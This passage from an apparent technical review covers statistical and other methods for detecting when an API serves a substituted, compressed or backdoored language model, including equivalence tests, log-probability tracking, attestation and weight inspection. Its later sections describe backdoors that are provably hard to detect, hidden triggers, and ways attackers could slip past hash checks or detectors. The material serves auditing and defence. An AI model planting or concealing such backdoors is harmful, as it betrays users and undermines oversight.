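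Tests that compare text can raise false alarms over trivial differences. One provider's software left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. The model equality test flagged that provider every time, and the rank-based test did so 19% of the time. Once Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the model equality test's rate fell to 21%. When they ran the same Llama model on two types of processor, the model equality test also flagged a difference 14% of the time and the rank-based test 9%, both above the intended 5%.

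### Comparing probabilities

Some APIs also return log-probabilities for the most likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these to detect changes with the single-letter prompt "x". They request one token of output ten times from each model, average each token's log-probability, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. They then use a permutation test to calculate the p-value.

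The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models, which they made by fine-tuning, pruning or adding random noise. They measured performance as the probability that an altered model gets a higher test statistic than an unaltered one, which would be 50% by chance.

| Method | Probability of ranking the altered model higher | Tokens per test (input and output) | Cost of hourly monitoring per year |
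|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 91.5% | 48 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on each of 100 algebra questions | 87.8% | about 220,000 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 67.0% | about 49,000 | $146 |

The second row shows how much information an overall accuracy score loses. Chauvin and colleagues compared the two models' accuracy on each question and averaged the absolute differences, so losses and gains could not cancel out. This worked almost as well as log-probabilities, with overlapping confidence intervals, but the two methods differ far more clearly in cost.

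Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights much less. This could make backdoored adapters like Lelle's harder to detect, although they usually take far more training than the mildest changes in this benchmark.

The main limitation is access, since only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. The method is also sensitive to changes in hardware and software. Cai and colleagues found that log-probabilities differed between processor types and between versions of the serving software, even in a controlled setting. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints with a very high threshold and still found 37 suspected changes in about four months. None of the providers they contacted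 confirmed what had happened, so nobody outside those companies knows how many were changes to the model.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that gets similar sensitivity from text alone by finding prompts on which two or more tokens tie for the highest probability. When the randomness in token choice is set close to zero, even a small change to the model can break the tie and change which token appears. The method performed about as well as those that use log-probabilities and cost one-thirtieth as much as the best text-only alternatives.

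### When only some responses come from another model

A provider might use a substitute model for only a share ε of its responses. If the substitute is less accurate by δ, the overall gap shrinks to εδ, and the number of items needed to detect it grows by a factor of about 1/ε², as with the server faults described earlier. Detecting a substitute that is five points less accurate than a 90% accurate reference takes 683 items per model if the substitute answers every request. If it answers one request in five, the gap is one point and detection takes 14,749 items per model. If it answers one in ten, detection takes 57,760.

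Partial replacement is easier to detect if the substitute sometimes gives answers that the reference model almost never would. Suppose half of the substitute's answers are recognisable in this way. If it handles 30% of requests, each query has a 15% chance of revealing it, and 10 queries give an 80% chance of at least one such answer. If it handles 3% of requests, the user needs 107 queries for the same 80% chance. Making the share ten times smaller multiplies the number of queries by about ten rather than a hundred, for the same reason that a flip test needs few queries when honest copies never flip. If the reference model also gives such answers fairly often, the number of queries again scales as about 1/ε².

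*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses this idea in an audit called IRIS. The audit prompts a model for random digits or strings, which language models generate with characteristic biases. A classifier learns these biases from the reference model and a library of possible substitutes. The audit then counts how many of the suspect model's answers look unlike the reference model's.

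Before it queries the suspect, IRIS also calculates how many queries it needs. For complete substitution, it runs a pilot with known models to measure how quickly the error falls as queries are added, then extrapolates. For example, if the error were 20% with one query and halved with each further query, it would fall below 1% at the sixth. In a test on six related models, this method reached the target reliability for 87% of pairs, compared with 73% when every pair got the same number of queries. Both methods averaged about nine queries per pair. For partial replacement, IRIS estimates how often the reference and each substitute give unusual answers, then finds the smallest number of queries that gives enough power.

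The researchers simulated partial replacement by mixing real answers from 17 models. With 30% of answers replaced, a test using 80 queries detected the substitute 85% of the time on average, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. An accuracy test would need about 6,700 items per model if the substitute were five points less accurate. The 85% average excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs because they were hard to tell apart, in some cases because the models were closely related. A backdoored copy is very closely related to the original, so these results are better evidence about detecting substitution than about detecting backdoors.

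IRIS can also estimate the share replaced, with an average error of about four percentage points when the substitute is in its library. However, when Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared providers that served the same open model, differences in compression or low-level software made 14 of 15 pairs distinguishable. A user who took the reference answers from one provider could therefore wrongly accuse another of substitution.

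### Access and number of queries

The next table lists the access each method needs and a typical number of queries. The results are for different kinds of change, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Access needed | Items or queries to the suspect model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by class | Labelled items from the affected class | 59 | 80% power for a fall from 90% to 70% |
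| Flips, honest copy never flips | Reference model's results on the same items, identical set-up | 299 | 95% chance of a flip at a 1% rate |
| Flips, honest rate of 1.3% | The same, plus reruns of the reference model | 2,770 | 80% power for a rate of 2.3% |
| Model equality testing | Text from both models | 250 | Median power of 77% against compressed and watermarked copies |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text from the suspect, weights of the reference model | 100 | Average power of 39% to 64% against 4-bit copies |
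| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities from both models | 10 | Ranks an altered model above an unaltered one 91.5% of the time |
| IRIS | Text from the suspect, the reference model and possible substitutes | 80 | Average power of 85% with 30% of answers replaced, for 218 of 272 pairs |

A user can combine a cheap, sensitive method with a slower one that is easier to interpret. Chauvin and colleagues suggest running log-probability tracking often and investigating more fully after each alarm. A paired accuracy test, overall and by class, could then show whether the change has made the model worse.

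## What do a passed and a failed test show?

Passing an ordinary significance test means only that the test did not detect an accuracy gap, and small tests rarely detect one. Showing that any gap is smaller than one percentage point requires an equivalence test. At 90% accuracy, this needs about 15,400 items per model, or 4,300 if both models answer the same items and exactly one of them is right on 5% of those items. The result applies only to items like those in the test. A failed test is evidence that the models differ, but it does not show why. If tampering is rare, most of the models that fail will be untampered.

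### Why a pass can mean very little

A significance test is easier to pass when the tester collects less data. With 100 items per model, a model whose accuracy has fallen from 90% to 85% will pass an unpaired test about 81% of the time. A supplier who wants a model to pass therefore has a reason to prefer a small test.

Medical researchers have often mistaken such a pass for proof that treatments are equivalent. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence after a test found no significant difference.

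*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model was as good as the original. None came with a maximum acceptable difference set in advance, and none came with released results for individual items on the relevant tasks.

Singh also reanalysed 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 1,398 of them, the compressed models were mostly volunteers' copies of models from 2023. Of these 1,398 comparisons, 4.9% showed equivalence within two points, 26.5% showed a significant difference, and 69% showed neither. The other 309 comparisons involved one vendor's newer copies, and 78% of them showed neither. Identical scores don't prove that two models are identical either, since some items had flipped in 128 of the 145 comparisons with exactly equal accuracies.

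### Confidence intervals and equivalence tests

One remedy is to report a confidence interval for the gap, which shows how large a loss is consistent with the data. With 26 losses and 24 gains on 1,000 items, for example, the 95% interval includes accuracy drops of up to 1.6 points.

The other remedy is an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as a margin fixed in advance, and the tester needs enough data to reject that. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss as large as the margin and one to rule out a gain as large. With each test at 5%, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

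The next table shows four possible results for a paired test with a flip rate of 5% and a margin of one point.

| Items | Losses | Gains | Gap (points) | 90% interval (points) | Significant difference? | Equivalence shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26 | 24 | 0.2 | −1.0 to 1.4 | No | No |
| 5,000 | 130 | 120 | 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.7 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 155 | 95 | 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.7 | Yes | No |
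| 20,000 | 550 | 450 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows have the same measured gap, but only the larger test is evidence of equivalence. In the last row, the loss is real but smaller than the margin. Similarly, in *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four of 12 models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points and the margin was 10.

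If there is no true gap, the number of items an equivalence test needs is

*n* = (*z*(α) + *z*(β/2))² × variance/margin².

Chance can push the interval past the margin on either side, so each side gets half of the 20% miss rate, and the multiplier is (1.645 + 1.282)² = 8.56. For two models with 90% accuracy, the unpaired variance is 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18, so a one-point margin requires 8.56 × 0.18/0.01² ≈ 15,400 items per model. With pairing and a flip rate of 5%, it requires 8.56 × 0.05/0.01² ≈ 4,300. Halving the margin quadruples both numbers.

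The required sample sizes in Singh's tables are 28% too small because Singh uses 0.842 in place of 1.282. A test of that size has 60% power instead of 80%. For example, for two compressed models with a flip rate of 17.7% and a margin of two points, Singh gives 2,730 items, while the formula above gives about 3,780.

Singh's multiplier is right for a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether the loss is smaller than the margin. Gains don't count against the model, so the test suits a buyer who would be happy with a better one. With a one-point margin and a flip rate of 5%, the test requires about 3,100 items.

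A true gap inside the margin makes equivalence harder to show. If the suspect model is really 0.5 points worse, the paired equivalence test needs about 12,400 items instead of 4,300. If the model is a full point worse, it has at most a 5% chance of passing, however many items are used.

### Who should set the margin?

Statistics can't determine the margin. *baymedr*, a paper on software for analysing medical trials, leaves the choice to experts in the field or to regulatory guidelines. Among studies of language models, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of five points because the groups of models it compared differed by 30 to 48 points, and it also reported results for margins of three and seven points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used three points on a 100-point quality scale, which is less than the typical disagreement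 between human raters.

Such margins are too wide for detecting tampering, since most of the backdoored models described earlier would pass with a margin of five points or even three. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, suggests asking what smallest difference would justify rejecting the new treatment, and how large a disadvantage its benefits would make acceptable. For a user who sends a model a million requests, a one-point loss means 10,000 more wrong answers. The people affected by those errors are better placed to set the margin than a supplier, who gains from a wide one.

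Harmless variation sets a practical lower limit on the margin. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's results on behavioural questions varied by up to about three points between server instances. Users who set a margin narrower than the variation in their own set-up would reject many untampered models.

A tester who sees the data before choosing a margin can always choose one wide enough for the test to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) therefore treats margins calculated from its own results as no more than limits on how large an effect could be. One of these limits was so wide that the paper calls the result inconclusive.

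Axelsson warns that standards can slip when each new treatment only has to match the previous one. Likewise, if a model loses 0.9 points in each of ten updates, every update is within a one-point margin, but the total loss is nine points. Comparing each version with the original avoids this.

### When the outputs do not change

A model's answers can change even when its accuracy stays equivalent. A theorem by Su and colleagues, which applies to every test that relies only on outputs, uses a quantity called the output shift, ε. This is the total variation distance between the two models' outputs, averaged over the test distribution. For each input, that distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of outputs. If each model always gives the same answer when an input is repeated, ε is the share of inputs on which the two models disagree.

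The theorem assumes that the tester draws *N* inputs independently from the test distribution. A test's advantage is its probability of flagging the tampered model minus its probability of flagging the original. The theorem has two parts:

- No test has an advantage greater than *N*ε.
- If ε is above zero, there is a test that tells the models apart with an error rate below *d* using (2/ε²) × ln(2/*d*) samples.

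The first part holds because each sample has at most a probability ε of revealing a difference, so *N* samples have at most a probability *N*ε of revealing one. The second part holds because some set of outputs must be at least ε more common in one model than in the other, and the tester can count how often those outputs occur. As with an accuracy gap, the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the difference.

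For example, if ε is 0.1%, a test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power has an advantage of 75 points, so it needs at least 0.75/0.001 = 750 samples. The second part guarantees an error rate below 5% with about 7.4 million samples, but it assumes that the tester knows which outputs to count, which is rarely true in practice. The number actually needed depends on the change. If the original model never gives the tampered model's unusual answers, about 1,600 samples give an 80% chance of seeing one.

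If ε is zero, *N*ε is zero for every *N*, so more data can't help. But ε depends on the test distribution, and the theorem doesn't rule out finding the change with different inputs. If one input in a million triggers a hidden behaviour, a tester who picks inputs at random needs a million on average to trigger it.

Su and colleagues also built DIB-Bench, a benchmark that makes one change at a time to a deployed system, such as replacing its model or altering its instructions. A rule-based scorer accepted 88.6% of the changed systems' answers, a small language model accepted 89.3%, and GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1%. Su and colleagues conclude that stronger judges are worse at detecting tampering.

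The evidence for that trend is mixed, because the three also accepted 97.6%, 99.9% and 99.7% of the unchanged system's answers. These rates are 9.0, 10.6 and 5.6 points higher than those for changed systems, so the small language model separated changed from unchanged systems slightly better than the rules did. GPT-5-nano did worst, but it had been asked to judge quality. When the researchers asked it to look for signs of tampering instead, it flagged 54.0% of the unchanged system's answers and slightly fewer from two kinds of changed system.

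In another experiment, a changed system made the same decision as the original on all 120 ordinary tasks but gave harmful outputs on 81% of inputs that contained a trigger. Su and colleagues treat ε as zero here. However, 120 matches show only with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of such decisions differ, and the outputs could differ in wording even when the decisions match.

### Backdoors that are provably hard to detect

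*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest trainer can produce classifiers that are almost impossible to tell from honestly trained ones.

The first result holds for any training procedure, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor such that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The two models therefore have practically the same accuracy on clean data. This result covers users who can only query the model, and someone who reads the weights might still notice the backdoor.

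The second result also covers users who have the weights and the training data, but it applies only to networks with one hidden layer and random features. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard to solve in practice. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and changes only the random numbers.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the second kind of result to deeper networks. They prove that the backdoored and honest models are so close statistically that even a detector with unlimited computing power has little advantage in telling them apart. The proof requires a fixed random first layer and later layers that stretch or shrink distances only by limited amounts. It also covers only one kind of backdoor, which lets its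 owner make very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

These proofs concern a trainer who can construct the weights or choose the random numbers. An attacker who can only poison the training data has less control. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites an argument by Kaneko that a model can acquire a backdoor from poisoned data only if the backdoor is learnable, and that a defender who has the weights can then reconstruct it.

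Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, study whether a universal detector of poisoned training data is possible. Such a detector would have to work for every distribution of clean data and every sufficiently different distribution of poisoned data. They prove that, if there are infinitely many possible data items, any detector does no better than random guessing in the worst case, even if it has the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly.

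When the number of possible items is finite, a universal detector needs a training set at least roughly as large as the square root of that number. For CIFAR-10 images and an error rate of 10%, that is at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ images, while the real training set has 50,000. The bound doesn't depend on how many clean items the defender has, so collecting more of them cannot remove it. But a real defender doesn't need a universal detector. Photographs are far from arbitrary patterns of pixels, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work when the defender makes assumptions about the data or the attack.

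### Why most failures may be false alarms

Quantisation, a software fault or a changed setting can cause a significant loss, so the loss alone doesn't identify its cause. In an extreme case from Singh, using a different rule to extract the final answer from the same output raised one model's accuracy on GSM8K from 23.2% to 56.6%.

An untampered model can also fail the test by chance. If a team screens 1,000 models, of which 1% are tampered, with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the test would flag 8 of the 10 tampered models and about 50 of the 990 untampered ones. Only 8 of the roughly 58 flagged models, or about 14%, would be tampered.

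The 80% power also assumes that tampering causes the accuracy gap the team planned for. If tampering causes no gap, the test flags tampered and untampered models equally often, and a flagged model is still 1% likely to be tampered.

The share of flagged models that are tampered depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of tampered models among those tested. In the audit of API resellers described earlier, 11 of 24 endpoints failed to match the advertised model. If the same share of tested models, 46%, were tampered, 93% of flagged models would be tampered. Lowering the false-positive rate also raises this percentage. At a rate of 0.1%, the team in the example would flag about one untampered model along with the 8 tampered ones, but the test would need 2.2 times as many items to keep its power at 80%.

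Repeating the test on new items removes most of the false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by a lasting, harmless fault. The next table shows the results if 50 of the 1,000 models have a harmless fault that lowers accuracy as much as tampering does.

| | Tampered | Harmless fault | No change | Tampered share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 10 | 50 | 940 | 1% |
| Flagged once | 8 | 40 | 47 | 8% |
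| Flagged again on new items | 6.4 | 32 | 2.4 | 16% |

Few of the models that fail two tests do so by chance, but five in six are still untampered. The team then has to look for the cause of the failures, which more accuracy tests won't reveal.

Pichler and colleagues criticise almost all published backdoor defences because they were tested only on backdoored models, with no false-positive rate reported. Without that rate, a user can't calculate how likely an alarm is to be correct.

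### Evidence that does not depend on outputs

A file hash can show that a model's weights are exactly those its developer published, which no accuracy test can do. It detects changes made after the developer recorded the hash, but if the published model already contained a backdoor, the hash will still match.

A hash check also covers only the components on the list. Su and colleagues changed two components that weren't on it. Changing a sampling setting altered 33% of outputs and changing a prompt template altered 78%, but every listed hash still matched. They also put a hidden behaviour in an unlisted component, and the system passed both the hash check and the ordinary tests. When a listed component changes, the mismatch shows which one, so an investigator knows where to start.

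API customers can't compute these hashes themselves, and a dishonest provider could report the expected values. Attestation addresses this by having hardware measure the software it loads and sign the result with a protected key, so customers can check the signature. Signed build records, which document how each component was built, offer a weaker form of the same assurance. Both depend on trusting whoever controls the keys, and neither shows that the approved model is harmless.

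Verified training checks how the model was made. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways a trainer could prove that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because one of their backdoors can be planted by changing those numbers alone. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the approach doesn't suit a customer who relies on the provider to design the training.

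Inspecting the weights can reveal a backdoor without running the suspect model. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* requires the trusted base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. It measures how strongly the suspect's weight changes respond to each token in the vocabulary, compares these responses with those of the clean versions, and reports the token that stands out most. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, that token was part of the trigger.

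A related score for deciding whether a model has a backdoor produced no false alarms on six clean models after a correction for differences in training. Six models are too few to show that the false alarm rate is low, since the true rate could still be as high as 39%.

Attackers who knew the method could defeat it without lowering clean accuracy. The experiments used models with at most about half a billion parameters, and larger models may be harder to inspect. The paper cites another weight-based detector whose probability of ranking a backdoored model above a clean one fell from 100% at 1.5 billion parameters to 65% at 7 billion (chance is 50%).
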